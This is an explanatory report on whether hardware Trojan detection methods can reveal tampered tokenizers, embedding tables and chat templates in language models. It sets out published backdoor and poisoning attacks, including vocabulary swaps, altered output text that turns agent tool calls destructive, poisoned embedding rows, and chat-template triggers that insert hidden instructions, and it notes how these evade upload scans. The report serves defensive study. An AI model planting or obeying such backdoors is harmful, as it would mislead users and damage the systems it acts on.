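# Whether golden-reference comparison from hardware Trojan detection can reveal tampered tokenizers and embedding tables in language models

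## Hardware Trojans, tokenizers and embedding tables

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to a chip's circuitry, usually built to stay inactive during testing. Engineers have searched for them for about two decades, mostly in two ways. The first is to measure or photograph a chip and compare the result with a golden reference, which is a chip, layout or model of a chip that they trust to be free of tampering. The second is rare-trigger testing, which uses inputs chosen to activate conditions that ordinary tests seldom reach.

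Language models, like chips, reach their users through a supply chain. A developer publishes a model as a set of files, other people convert, compress and re-upload them, and users download whichever version suits their machine. The download includes a tokenizer and an embedding table. The tokenizer turns text into token numbers before the model runs and turns token numbers back into text afterwards. The embedding table is a matrix of learned numbers, with one row per token, through which the model reads its input. Altering either can change a model's behaviour without retraining it, as Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2023) showed for the tokenizer in *Training-free Lexical Backdoor Attacks on Language Models*. Whether hardware Trojan detection methods would catch such a change depends on details of both fields, starting with how a chip comes to be made by someone its designer does not trust.

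### Who designs a chip and who manufactures it

Most companies that design chips own no factory. These "fabless" companies rely on outside factories, called foundries, to make their chips. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) attributes this arrangement to the huge investment and years of process knowledge that a modern production line requires, which few design firms could match. The designer's finished product is therefore a file, typically in the GDS II format, that specifies the geometry of the transistors and the wires between them. The foundry uses this layout to make masks, which serve as stencils for producing the silicon chips.

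The designer sees little of what happens after the hand-over. The foundry is usually in a different legal jurisdiction, as *LIB-TRAP* (2026) points out, and the designer has to trust that the returned chips match the file. The chips can be tampered with even if the foundry as a company is honest. Dorschel and colleagues list as possible attackers an interceptor who alters the file in transit, an intruder in the foundry's file storage and a rogue process engineer. One person with access to the files is enough, because the rest of the production line will process an altered layout as routine work. A malicious change in silicon can't be patched and stays for the life of the device.

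Such a change can be tiny. Designers assemble most digital chips from standard cells, small predesigned blocks that each perform one logical operation. Dorschel and colleagues consider an attacker who can only swap cells for others from the same library. They found pairs of cells that compute opposite results but look alike, or nearly alike, in the electron microscope images they studied. Using such swaps, they built a backdoor into Ibex, a small processor core, that gives a program privileges it should not have.

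### Trigger and payload

A hardware Trojan consists of a trigger, which is the condition that activates it, and a payload, which is what it then does. *An Automated Framework for Generating Stealthy Cell-Embedded Hardware Trojans* (2026) illustrates both with three signals. A wire in the original circuit carries a signal P. The Trojan inverts P when two other signals, T1 and T2, are both 1, so the wire now carries P XOR (T1 AND T2). The circuit behaves as designed for the other three combinations of T1 and T2. If P controls whether a program may read protected memory, inverting it can let the program read memory it should not have access to.

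An attacker prefers T1 and T2 to be signals that are rarely 1, because otherwise a test engineer would soon trigger the Trojan by accident. If each is 1 in only one clock cycle out of a thousand, and the two are independent, both are 1 in one cycle out of a million. Adding more signals makes the condition rarer. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) describes a Trojan whose trigger responds to only one of the 2^n possible combinations of n inputs, and whose payload is a selector switch that routes secret data to an output. With n = 32, that is one combination in 4.3 billion, and a tester applying a million random inputs per second would take a little over an hour on average to hit it. With n = 64, the same tester would take more than half a million years.

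A trigger can also be sequential, counting events and firing only after enough of them, so that no single input reveals the Trojan. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always active, but ordinary testing has a fair chance of detecting these. With the stealthy designs, the chip passes its tests because every answer it gives during them is correct.

### A good design altered, or a bad design bought

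In the cases so far, someone altered a sound design on its way to becoming a chip. A design can also contain a Trojan from the start. Designers buy finished blocks, such as a memory controller or an encryption unit, from other firms and combine them with their own work. *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Rekhi, Amberiadis and colleagues, 2025), a white paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, divides a chip's life into eight stages, from concept to end of life. It identifies three at which a Trojan can enter: design, integration (where the bought blocks are combined with the rest) and manufacturing.

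When a foundry alters a sound layout, the designer can compare the chip with the original. If the Trojan came in a bought-in block, however, the layout already contains it and an honest foundry reproduces it, so the chip matches the layout and the comparison finds nothing. Research on detecting altered chips therefore tends to assume that the layout is free of Trojans. Dorschel and colleagues state that the design in their study is benign when it leaves the design house, and they exclude disloyal employees, subverted design software and malicious third-party blocks.

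Rekhi and colleagues rank the excluded case, in which the designer is malicious, as the more severe one. On their ten-point scale, a Trojan planted by the designer, integrator and manufacturer in collusion scores 10. Without the manufacturer the score falls to 8, and without the designer it falls to 6. They reason that a designer knows the circuit's internals and can pick a very rare trigger, while a manufacturer has to fit extra hardware into a finished layout, where it is easier to spot. They acknowledge that the scores reflect a judgement about order and are not measurements. The cell swaps in Ibex weaken the point about manufacturers, since a swap adds no hardware, but the designer still knows best where to hide something in the design.

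The same distinction applies to models. If a third party alters a sound model and uploads the result, the publisher's original exists somewhere and differs from the altered version. If the publisher released a malicious tokenizer in the first place, every faithful copy will match it.

### From text to token numbers and back

A neural network calculates with numbers and has no direct access to text. An example is the sentence "I like tokenization" given to a model from Qwen, the language-model team of the Chinese company Alibaba. Qwen's documentation also uses the word "tokenization" as an example.

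The tokenizer first splits the sentence into fragments, using a method that Qwen's *Key Concepts* identifies as byte-level byte pair encoding. This method starts with the text as a string of single bytes and applies a list of merge rules, each of which joins two neighbouring fragments into one. Rules higher on the list go first. If a toy list has the rules "a + t" and "c + at", in that order, the letters c, a, t, s become c, at, s and then cat, s. The process stops there because no rule joins the last two fragments. If a new rule, "c + a", is added at the top of the list, the same letters become ca, t, s and merge no further, because no separate "a" is left to join with "t". The order of the rules therefore affects how a word splits, even if the set of permitted fragments stays the same.

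In Qwen's example, the word "tokenization", with its leading space, splits into " token" and "ization". If the two common words are one token each, the sentence has four tokens: "I", " like", " token" and "ization".

The tokenizer's next component is its vocabulary, a list that pairs each text fragment with a token number. The documentation for *Qwen3Tokenizer* in Keras, a widely used neural network library, specifies exactly these two components, a dictionary from tokens to numbers and a list of merges. Our four fragments might have the numbers 7, 52, 310 and 94 (invented here for brevity). One of the untampered tokenizers that Huang and colleagues examined turns the two words "Joe Biden" into three tokens, 3533, 7226 and 2368, and puts 101 and 102 at the two ends of the whole text. The tokens 101 and 102 are control tokens, which don't represent words but mark structure, such as where a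 text or a speaker's turn begins.

A token number is just the address of a row in the embedding table, so token 310 is no closer in meaning to token 311 than to token 90,000. In Qwen3-8B, a 2025 model with about eight billion learned numbers, each row holds 4,096 of them. If a sentence consists of tokens 7, 52, 310 and 94, the software copies out those four rows, turning the sentence into a block of 4 by 4,096 numbers. Training has adjusted the rows so that tokens with similar uses tend to have similar rows, and the model's knowledge of individual tokens begins with these rows.

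From here on, the network receives only the rows, not the original letters or token numbers. If someone pairs a fragment with a different token number, or overwrites that number's row, the later layers process a different input even though their own weights are exactly as the publisher released them. The closest equivalent on a chip would be faulty wiring between the input pins and an otherwise perfect processor.

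Qwen3-8B passes the block through 36 layers of calculation, which produce a final list of 4,096 numbers at the position of the last token. To choose the next token, the model uses the output matrix, which has one row per token, like the embedding table. It multiplies the final list with each row, number by number, and adds up the products to get that token's score. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities by raising the constant *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results for all tokens. The software picks a token according to these probabilities, perhaps number 13, and the tokenizer looks up that number in the vocabulary to find its text, a full stop. The sentence now reads "I like tokenization." and the loop starts again with five tokens, repeating until the model produces a control token that ends the text.

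The vocabulary therefore affects both input and output, whereas the merge rules affect only input. Whether the embedding table also affects output directly depends on the model. "Tied" models use a single matrix as both the embedding table and the output matrix. The documentation of fairseq2, a model-building library from Meta, offers tying as a simple switch. In a tied model, changing a row affects both how the model represents a token in the input and how likely it is to produce that token. Qwen3-8B uses two separate matrices.

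### Where each part is stored, and how large it is

Discussions of this kind of tampering easily lump the tokenizer and the embedding table together as small components that ship apart from the model. The description fits only the tokenizer. The file list that Qwen publishes for Qwen3-8B, together with the dimensions in Qwen's configuration file, gives these sizes:

| Part of Qwen3-8B | Where it is | Size |
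|---|---|---|
| Complete tokenizer (tokenizer.json) | Its own text file | 11.4 MB |
| Vocabulary (vocab.json) | Its own text file | 2.78 MB |
| Merge rules (merges.txt) | Its own text file | 1.67 MB |
| Embedding table | Inside the weight files | 1.24 GB |
| Output matrix | Inside the weight files | 1.24 GB |
| Whole download | 15 files | 16.4 GB |

The two matrices do not appear in the list under their own names. According to the configuration, each has 151,936 rows of 4,096 numbers, which comes to 1.24 GB at two bytes per number. The embedding table is more than a hundred times the size of the largest tokenizer file and about a thirteenth of the model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has similar proportions, with 128,256 rows of the same length and a table of 1.05 GB.

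Anyone can open the tokenizer files in a text editor and look up which number belongs to which word. The embedding table is stored in binary among the other weights, and a person looking at row 310 would see 4,096 small fractions but couldn't tell whether they were correct. Each row takes up 8,192 bytes, roughly one two-millionth of the download.

The same download also contains two copies of the vocabulary and merge rules, one in tokenizer.json and one in the two smaller files, and the user's software determines which copy takes effect. Checking vocab.json does little for someone whose program loads tokenizer.json.

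Some oddities in these files are harmless, and it helps to know them before looking for malicious ones. The embedding table usually has more rows than the tokenizer has tokens. When yinanxu, in *several concerns about tokenizer and model embedding*, asked about 85 surplus rows in an earlier Qwen model, the answer was that the developers round the number of rows up to a multiple of 128, which suits the hardware, and that the model does not use the extras. (The 151,936 rows of Qwen3-8B are 1,187 times 128.)

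File size is also a poor guide, because it can differ widely between a developer's own releases. The tokenizer.json of Qwen3-8B is 11.4 MB and that of Qwen3-8B-Base is 7.03 MB, although vocab.json and merges.txt have the same listed sizes in both. The most likely explanation is formatting, since a program can write the same entries to a text file more or less compactly. Formatting may also explain a similar difference between two copies of Llama 3.1. Soon after the model's release, tokenizer.json was 9.09 MB in *Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct*, NousResearch's re-upload of Meta's model, while it is 17.2 MB in jasonludwig's *trojan-llama-8b*. The uploader openly labels the latter as containing a backdoor, but does not specify that the backdoor is in the tokenizer.

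GGUF, a popular format for running models on personal computers, stores the tokenizer and weights together in a single file that is meant to contain everything a program needs. The llama.cpp project introduced the format in August 2023, according to PRONOM's *GGML Universal File (GGUF)*, an entry in the UK National Archives' register of file formats. ggml's *gguf.md*, the format's specification, puts labelled entries in the first part of the file. These include the list of tokens in order of their numbers, the merge rules, the numbers of the control tokens and the chat template, which is the pattern for arranging a conversation into one text. The second part holds the weights, including the embedding table, named "token_embd", and the output matrix, named "output". A user who downloads a GGUF file therefore gets both the tokenizer and the embedding table from whoever converted the model,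 and has no separate tokenizer file to inspect.

Conversion also tends to change the weights. Most people choose GGUF to save memory, and Hugging Face's *GGUF* documentation describes the many quantized data types the format supports, which store each weight in fewer bits. Quantizing rounds the weights, so under the specification the stored weights need only be close or identical to the originals. A converted embedding table can therefore differ from the publisher's in nearly every entry even if no one has tampered with it. The token list stored with it is text and needs no rounding.

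Two chips made from one design always differ physically, and much of the work of comparing them goes into telling these harmless differences, called process variation, apart from a Trojan. Engineers also cannot read a finished chip directly; they have to measure it from outside or grind it down and examine it under a microscope. A file has no process variation, and its holder can read every byte and easily make an exact copy. Which of the two detection methods, comparison or rare-trigger testing, still works on a file?

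## How tokenizers and embedding tables have been tampered with

Comparison can find any tampering that changes a file, if the original is still available. Testing can find tampering only if a test input triggers it, and the published cases differ greatly in how likely that is. Some affect almost everything a user types, while others affect only text containing a rare word. The cases come from academic papers and demonstrations by technology and security companies, and many of the measurements are on models that are very small by today's standards.

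### Giving a word the wrong token number

Huang and colleagues describe their Training-Free Lexical Backdoor Attack as the first to target the tokenizer alone. They write that it manipulates the tokenizer's "embedding dictionary", by which they mean the vocabulary, not the embedding table. The attack leaves the embedding table and all the other weights as the publisher released them, so a check of the weight files alone would find nothing.

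The simpler version of the attack swaps the token numbers of two words. Suppose a vocabulary assigns 500 to "warm" and 700 to "cold", and someone switches the numbers. A user who types "The soup is warm" still sees that sentence on the screen, but the model receives the embedding rows for "The soup is cold" and may respond well to that sentence instead.

The other version keeps the word and adds one or more tokens beside it, so the model receives text the user never wrote. In one example from Huang and colleagues, "Joe Biden" still yields its usual three tokens, but with an extra one in front, and a model that picks out names no longer finds the name.

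They tried both versions on three tasks: judging whether a text is positive or negative, picking out names, and translating English into German. Each task had three models, one for each of three common ways of splitting text into fragments, which makes nine models if BERT, an early Google language model, is counted twice. Success is the share of sentences containing a target word for which the model gave the answer the attacker wanted. The loss is the fall in the model's usual score on ordinary text. Each task uses a different score, with a maximum of 100.

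| Task | Success, swapped words | Success, added tokens | Loss, swapped words | Loss, added tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 78–87% | 70–97% | 0.3–1.2 points | 0.5–4.5 points |
| Picking out names | 100% | 80–92% | 0.1–0.2 points | 0.3–4.3 points |
| Translation | 100% | 100% | None | None |

The 100% success rate for swapped names is unsurprising, because a name whose number now belongs to another word is missing from the model's input, so no model could find it. When the task was judging reviews, swapping a few positive words failed about one time in six, probably because a positive review usually contains several. Every success rate on one of the two review collections is a multiple of 1/32, which suggests that the test used only 32 sentences. In a sample that small, one sentence changes the rate by about three percentage points.

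The unchanged translation scores are expected, because they come from sentences without any target word, which should turn into the same token numbers as before. The small losses elsewhere show that the tampering can affect more than its target. A swap changes two words, and the second may appear in any text. Adding tokens changes how the target word splits, which can affect other words that share its fragments. The losses generally grew as Huang and colleagues added more tokens.

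These experiments date from 2023 and used models from around 2019 and 2020, most of them adapted to a single narrow task. Current chat models also look up each fragment in a vocabulary, so the same edit would alter their input. The success rates may differ, however, because a model that makes better use of context might work out the intended meaning from the rest of the sentence.

The triggers are unusual by the standards of hardware Trojans. A Trojan's designer looks for a condition that testers will almost never meet, whereas Huang and colleagues mostly chose their target words from the most frequent adjectives, topics and names in the test data. An attacker could pick a rarer word, but couldn't add a further condition, such as "only if the user also mentions a bank". A vocabulary only lists text fragments and their numbers, so a wrong number applies every time its fragment occurs.

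In June 2024, NVIDIA's *Secure LLM Tokenizers to Maintain Application Integrity* described a cruder edit than a swap. It changes one word's number to that of another word, so the two share a number and the first word's old number is unused. Each fragment in a vocabulary should have its own number, but common loading software does not enforce this. Anyone who reads the file can see the duplicate. A swap leaves no duplicate or unused number, because the two fragments only exchange numbers.

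NVIDIA's security team also notes that if an application logs only text, its log will show the correct input and a strange output, but not the token IDs that contain the error. An attacker doesn't have to publish a tampered tokenizer. Someone with access to the user's machine can edit the copy in the local cache, or can edit the tokenizer while the user's company is building the software package that will run the model. The file may therefore be altered after it arrives and before a program loads it.

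### Changing how text splits

An attacker can also do harm without changing what any word means. In *When Tokenizers Drift*, a demonstration from the security company Trend Micro, Verma and Zhang altered the merge rules of five small models so that text split into more tokens. This roughly doubled the number of tokens per character in English, from 0.321 to between 0.64 and 0.73.

Commercial services charge by the token, so the bill doubles too. At the $8 per million tokens that Verma and Zhang assume, a thousand requests of 1,500 characters each would cost $3.85 with GPT-2's original rules and $8.17 with the altered ones. The altered rules also reduce how much English text fits in a 4,000-token context window, from about 12,500 characters to about 5,900. Splitting the text into tokens took 8 to 40% longer, measured near the slow end of the requests.

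The experiment is narrower than it looks, because all five models start from the same 0.321 tokens per character and so presumably use the same tokenizer or nearly so. Verma and Zhang write that Chinese and Hindi had larger percentage increases than English, but their figures give increases of 112% for English, 114% for Chinese and 75% for Hindi, so the claim is wrong for Hindi. Hindi did need the most tokens of the three both before and after. Verma and Zhang also write that the models answered normally throughout, but they did not measure the quality of the answers, and a model may well do worse when it receives familiar words in unfamiliar pieces.

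This should be the easiest of the published cases to notice without looking at any files, because it affects nearly all text and can be detected by counting tokens per character.

The file tokenizer.json can also contain a normalizer, a set of rules that clean up text before the tokenizer splits it, for example by converting capitals to lowercase or unifying different kinds of spaces. In a second demonstration, Verma and Zhang changed these rules, and a harmless-looking exchange with a customer-service chatbot ended with another program downloading a safe file used to test antivirus software. This required a carelessly built application that executed any reply that looked like a command.

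Verma and Zhang also name control tokens as a target, because a model that receives the wrong ones might not follow the developer's instructions. They did not test this.

### Changing the text that comes out

The vocabulary is used for both input and output, so an attacker can falsify what the model writes instead of what it reads. Divyanshu (May 2026) demonstrated this for HiddenLayer, another security company, in *Tokenizer Tampering*. The edit replaces the text of one vocabulary entry but keeps its number. The model performs the same calculation and chooses the same token, but the tokenizer converts that token's number into the replacement text.

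This matters most when a program reads the model's output. Many models now work as agents, writing short structured requests (tool calls) that other software carries out, for instance by opening a web page or running a command. Divyanshu demonstrated three attacks, each of which needed only one altered entry. The first sent the web addresses in the model's output through a server the attacker controlled, the second replaced a harmless command with a destructive one, and the third accompanied every legitimate tool call with another that the model had not chosen.

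The edit works on models in SafeTensors, ONNX and GGUF formats. The first two use the same tokenizer.json, while a GGUF file contains its own token list, so there are two places to check for it.

Divyanshu reports no success rates and no number of trials. This hardly matters for the substitution itself, since looking up a number in a list gives the same result every time. The amount of damage, however, depends on how often the model produces the altered token and on what the receiving software does with the text, and a demonstration built to succeed is a poor guide to either. The tokenizer also uses this list on input, so the edit might change how incoming text splits, an effect Divyanshu does not discuss.

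Users often fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples, but this does not remove the altered entry either, because fine-tuning changes the weights and not the vocabulary. Every model derived from the tampered one inherits the entry. It could spread widely, since NVIDIA says a single tokenizer may serve hundreds of derived models.

The logs now mislead in the opposite way. The model outputs the right token IDs, but the text is wrong, so a person who reads only the text would conclude that the model had made a mistake. In hardware Trojan terms, the trigger is the model's choice of a particular token, and that token can be common. In the demonstration with the additional tool calls, the first tool call in any test would set off the Trojan. The tester would still have to check what the model sent to the tool, because the answer on the screen may seem normal.

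### Overwriting rows of the embedding table

Changing the embedding table means changing the weight files. In the earlier of two studies, *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) overwrote the embedding rows of five rare words in BERT, then trained the model's weights to strengthen the effect. They designed the attack for a victim who downloads the model and fine-tunes it for their own use.

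Rare words suit this plan because a common word would keep setting off the backdoor in unrelated text, and someone would notice. Fine-tuning also barely changes a rare word's row in the embedding table, because the word seldom appears in the training examples.

After fine-tuning with standard settings, inserting a trigger word made the model call 100% of negative film reviews positive. The attack also got 97 to 100% of offensive posts past a filter meant to detect them. It got only 58 to 61% of spam past a spam filter, which Kurita and colleagues attribute to most spam being blatant. When they had no access to the victim's own training data, the spam filter's score on ordinary mail also fell from 99 to 69, a drop any user would notice.

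They also measured the effect of the overwritten rows alone, using fine-tuning with larger adjustments at each step, which weakens the backdoor. Overwriting only the rows flipped 30 to 39% of the reviews, compared with 50 to 63% for the full attack under the same conditions. An untampered model misjudged 6%.

In *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked a BERT model by replacing only the embedding row for a single rare word. They calculated the new row for that specific model and scaled it to the same length as the old one (the square root of the sum of its squared entries), so a search for rows of unusual length would miss it.

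On short film reviews, the altered model gave the attacker's answer for 100% of the sentences that contained the trigger word, while its accuracy on ordinary sentences stayed at exactly 92.55%. The model uses an embedding row only when that row's token is in the text, so its calculation for a sentence without the trigger word is the same as before. Accuracy fell by at most 0.03 points on some of the other collections, perhaps because a few of the ordinary texts contained the trigger word.

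The attack succeeded less often in some tests with longer reviews. The lowest rate was 73%, when Yang and colleagues had prepared the row using much shorter sentences than those they then attacked. Rows prepared on long passages of general text from Wikipedia worked at least 98.6% of the time, without any data from the victim's task. Retraining the whole model on the same kind of text was easier to notice from the model's behaviour than changing the row, because it cut ordinary accuracy to 62% and 50% on two of the three review collections.

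Yang and colleagues then fine-tuned altered models on clean data, and the trigger still worked 98 to 100% of the time. Kurita and colleagues found 30 to 39% for overwritten rows alone. The results do not contradict each other, because the two groups constructed their rows differently and the lower figure comes from harsher fine-tuning. It remains unclear how well a single altered row survives heavy retraining.

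Both groups attacked classifiers, which produce labels rather than text, so neither experiment could show how an altered embedding row affects the output of a chat model with tied input and output embeddings.

A tampered embedding row can be harmless in the model that carries it. Researchers have designed "breaker tokens" that take effect only after a tokenizer transplant, in which someone adds tokens from one model (the donor) to another (the base) by calculating new embedding rows for them. An attacker can also leave the stored table unchanged. *Embedding Poisoning* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed that code added to a download can alter the embedding values while the model runs.

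### Adding conditions to the chat template

The chat template, which arranges a conversation into one text for the model, usually ships in the same package as the tokenizer. It is also a text file or part of one, but unlike a vocabulary, it is a small program and can contain conditions.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, added fewer than ten lines to templates that may run to hundreds. The new lines check the user's message for a certain phrase and, if it is there, insert hidden instructions into the text that the model receives. Because this attack has a separate trigger and payload, it is much closer to a hardware Trojan than any altered vocabulary entry is. Without the phrase, the altered template produces the same text as the original, so a tester who never uses the phrase will see nothing wrong.

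The experiments covered eighteen models from seven families, including Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3, with between one and 72 billion parameters. When the phrase was present, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15%. Without the phrase, accuracy changed by less than two percentage points. These results are a better guide to present risk than those for BERT because people use these models for chat. Fogel and colleagues also found that the attack tended to work better on models that follow instructions more faithfully, but they do not claim to have established why.

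*BadTemplate* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a different design, an altered template inside the tokenizer package, on six open and three closed models and reports success rates of up to 100%. The template inserts a hidden instruction into every conversation. The instruction includes the trigger condition, which the model has to apply. The answers may look normal until the trigger appears, but the text that reaches the model is wrong from the first message. Anyone who prints that text will find the instruction, whereas with the design of Fogel and colleagues, the same check finds nothing until somebody writes the trigger phrase.

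### Cases outside research

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists tokenizer manipulation and hidden prompt templates among supply-chain weaknesses, but none of the sources consulted reports a tampered tokenizer, embedding table or chat template being used against real victims. Verma and Zhang show a cloned model repository with an altered tokenizer on Hugging Face, the largest platform for sharing models, but they present it as part of an attack scenario, not as something they discovered. Fogel and colleagues uploaded their own poisoned models to the same platform and took them down afterwards.

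The malicious uploads researchers have found there are more conventional. *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (2026) reports four samples of real malware. One was a reverse shell, a program that connects the victim's computer to the attacker's and lets the attacker control it. Hugging Face removed the model carrying it within two days of the report.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried. Hugging Face scans uploads for known malware and for files that can run dangerous code when a program loads them. Altered vocabulary entries and templates made of ordinary commands fall into neither category. The scans did not flag the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded.

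### The cases side by side

The last column of the table lists what an inspector could see in the files or in the model's input and output. "Not disclosed" means the researchers withheld the details for safety.

| Case | What it alters | Amount altered | When it acts | Trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, swapped words | Vocabulary | Two entries per swap | Whenever either word is in the input | Two numbers exchanged, no duplicates |
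| Huang and colleagues, added tokens | Vocabulary | A few entries | Whenever the target word is in the input, sometimes with other words | Extra tokens beside the word |
| NVIDIA | Vocabulary | One entry | Whenever the word is in the input | Two words share one number |
| Verma and Zhang, splitting | Merge rules | Not disclosed | On nearly all input | About twice as many tokens per character |
| Verma and Zhang, tidying | Normalizer in tokenizer.json | Not disclosed | When text matches an altered rule | Tokens that do not match the typed text |
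| Divyanshu | Vocabulary, in tokenizer.json or GGUF | The text of one entry | Whenever the model produces the token | Right token numbers, wrong text |
| Kurita and colleagues | Embedding table and other weights | Five rows, plus further training | When a rare trigger word is in the input | Differences across the weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Embedding table | One row | When a rare trigger word is in the input | One different row, of normal length |
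| Fogel and colleagues | Chat template | Fewer than ten lines | When the user's message contains a phrase | Extra lines in the template |
| Wang and colleagues | Chat template | One inserted instruction | When the input contains a trigger word or sentence | Hidden instruction in every conversation |

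## How chips are compared with a golden reference

Engineers compare a chip with a golden reference by measuring its power draw or signal delays, or by imaging its cells under an electron microscope. Process variation causes slight differences in all of these even among Trojan-free chips, so engineers have to judge whether a chip differs from the reference by more than this variation normally causes.

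### Why an inactive Trojan still leaves a trace

A side channel is a physical quantity, such as power, delay or electromagnetic emission, that reveals what a circuit is doing. Side channels suit Trojan detection because the tester does not have to find the trigger. UNM's *HOST Hardware Trojans III* (2017), a set of lecture slides from the University of New Mexico, splits a chip's power consumption P into two parts:

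P = (½CV² + QV) × f × N + V × I

The first part is the power used to switch signals between 0 and 1. It depends on the supply voltage V, the clock frequency f and the amount of switching N, while C and Q describe the charge each switch uses. The second part is leakage, a small current I that flows through the gates as long as the power is on. A Trojan's gates leak even if its trigger condition never occurs, and some also switch occasionally because their inputs keep changing. Only the first part depends on the clock frequency, so a tester can separate the two by running the chip at a fast and a slow clock speed.

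A Trojan also slows signals down. Vakil, Behnia and colleagues (2020) explain in *LASCA* that the trigger adds electrical load to each wire it taps, and the payload adds a gate that the altered signal must pass through. Both delays are present even when the Trojan is inactive.

### Measuring some chips, then destroying them

Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007) turned these traces into a detection method in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*. It has four steps:

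1. Take a few chips from the batch, run a fixed set of inputs through each, and record the power or another side channel.
2. Take the same chips apart layer by layer and compare scans of each layer with the original masks.
3. If the chips prove sound, calculate the average and the normal spread of their recorded measurements. The result is the "fingerprint" of the design.
4. Run the same inputs through the remaining chips and reject any whose measurements fall outside the spread.

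The measurements have to come first because a chip can't be measured after it is taken apart, so the golden reference in this method is a set of recordings from chips that have since been destroyed.

If the foundry had put a Trojan in every chip, the inspection in step 2 could already expose it. The fingerprint is more useful against a foundry that alters only some chips. If one chip in a hundred contains a Trojan and an engineer opens ten, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten has one. Jin and Makris make the same objection in *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint* (2008), where they say that destructive inspection alone cannot guarantee that the unopened chips are free of Trojans.

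The inputs have to be few enough to run on every chip but still exercise most of the circuit, since a Trojan in an idle part of the circuit adds little to the measurement beyond its leakage current.

### Deciding how far is too far

Process variation makes step 4 difficult. It arises because no factory can hold every temperature, pressure and thickness exactly constant. Vaikuntapu, Sahula and Bhargava (2022) distinguish two kinds in *Variability aware Golden Reference Free methodology for Hardware Trojan Detection*. Variation between chips affects all the transistors on a chip in a similar way. Variation within a chip depends on where each transistor sits, and is normally smaller.

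In its simplest form, the decision rule compares a single measurement with the average. Let m be the average for sound chips and s their standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. For a chip with measurement x, the distance is

d = |x − m| / s

and the tester rejects the chip if d is greater than some threshold k. A low threshold rejects many sound chips, while a high one lets more Trojans through. If the measurements of sound chips follow a bell curve, k = 3 rejects about 27 sound chips in 10,000 and k = 4 rejects fewer than one. Vakil and colleagues use a threshold of four standard deviations in their own method.

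Suppose sound chips draw 100 milliwatts on average, with a standard deviation of 2. (These numbers are invented.) A large Trojan that adds 10% to the power of an otherwise average chip brings it to 110 milliwatts. The distance is 5, and the tester rejects the chip. A Trojan that adds 0.1% brings it to 100.1 milliwatts, for a distance of 0.05. Many sound chips are further from the average than that. With k = 3, a chip from this batch has a 0.270% chance of rejection without the small Trojan and a 0.273% chance with it, so the test is practically useless against the small Trojan.

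A tester can remove the noise of the measuring equipment by averaging repeated readings, as Agrawal and colleagues argue, but averaging does not remove variation from manufacturing. A chip that draws 102 milliwatts because of how it was made will draw that much every time.

Comparing several measurements of one chip is more promising. The tester might record the power at two moments, A and B. A chip with leaky transistors draws more than average at both, so the difference between the two readings varies much less from chip to chip than either reading, perhaps with a standard deviation of 0.02 milliwatts. If the small Trojan adds its 0.1 milliwatts at moment A but not at B, it shifts the difference by five standard deviations, which is enough for the tester to reject the chip.

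Agrawal and colleagues apply this idea to whole recordings, using the Karhunen–Loève expansion to break the recordings of Trojan-free chips down into patterns, ordered by how much the chips vary in each. A Trojan that is invisible in the patterns with large variation may stand out in those where Trojan-free chips barely differ. The technique copes best with variation between chips, because a shift shared by the whole chip tends to cancel out. Variation within a chip has no such regularity and limits what the comparison can find. This variation is not always small, and in their simulations Vaikuntapu and colleagues allow the voltage at which transistors switch on to vary by up to 20% between chips and 15% within them.

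UNM also describes an experiment in which Aarestad and colleagues tested 45 real chips with built-in circuits that could imitate a Trojan's extra current at nine positions. They measured the supply current at four points on each chip and plotted the readings from each pair of points against each other, making six plots. With the imitation Trojans switched off, the chips lay close to a straight line in each plot. They counted a chip as suspect if it fell more than three standard deviations from the line in at least one plot. Correcting each chip's readings for its own electrical resistance narrowed the spread and exposed more of the imitation Trojans.

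### How small a Trojan can be

Agrawal and colleagues used simulated power measurements of circuits for AES and RSA, two widely used encryption methods. Their Trojans ranged from 0.01% to 10% of the circuit's size. Some were designed to activate after a certain number of clock cycles, and others when a particular value appeared in the circuit. The simulated process variation was ±2%, ±5% or ±7.5%.

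Agrawal and colleagues report that signal processing can detect Trojans 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the main circuit. Jin and Makris interpret the results more cautiously. They say that simple inspection of power consumption could not find the Trojans, and that the more refined analysis worked only if the Trojan was relatively large and the process variation relatively low. They consider process variation of ±7.5% realistic for advanced factories and warn that small Trojans can escape the method at that level. The figure of 10,000 is therefore better understood as the method's performance in favourable conditions.

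Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) repeat this figure in *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, writing that side channels can typically detect only Trojans that are at most three to four orders of magnitude smaller than the design. They take the figure from the 2007 paper, so it is not a second measurement.

A detection limit expressed as a fraction of the chip also lets larger Trojans go undetected as chips grow. On a chip with a billion transistors, one ten-thousandth is 100,000 transistors, and a working Trojan can be far smaller than that. Agrawal and colleagues expected that finding even smaller Trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require engineers to design the chips differently.

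Jin and Makris tried to avoid this limit by measuring delays instead of total power. Total power includes every part of the chip, so a Trojan's share of it shrinks as the chip gets bigger. A signal path passes through only a small part of the chip, so one extra gate can noticeably change its delay, however many gates lie elsewhere.

In one study, researchers simulated 990 unaltered and 800 altered chips, each containing a small circuit for DES, an older encryption method. All the chips were subject to process variation of ±7.5%. The researchers ran 163 test inputs and recorded the delay at each of the circuit's 64 outputs, which gave 10,432 delays per chip. For each output, they reduced a chip's 163 delays to three numbers, plotted these as a point in three-dimensional space, and drew the smallest convex shape that contained the points of all the unaltered chips. A chip counted as genuine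 only if its point was inside or near the shape for all 64 outputs.

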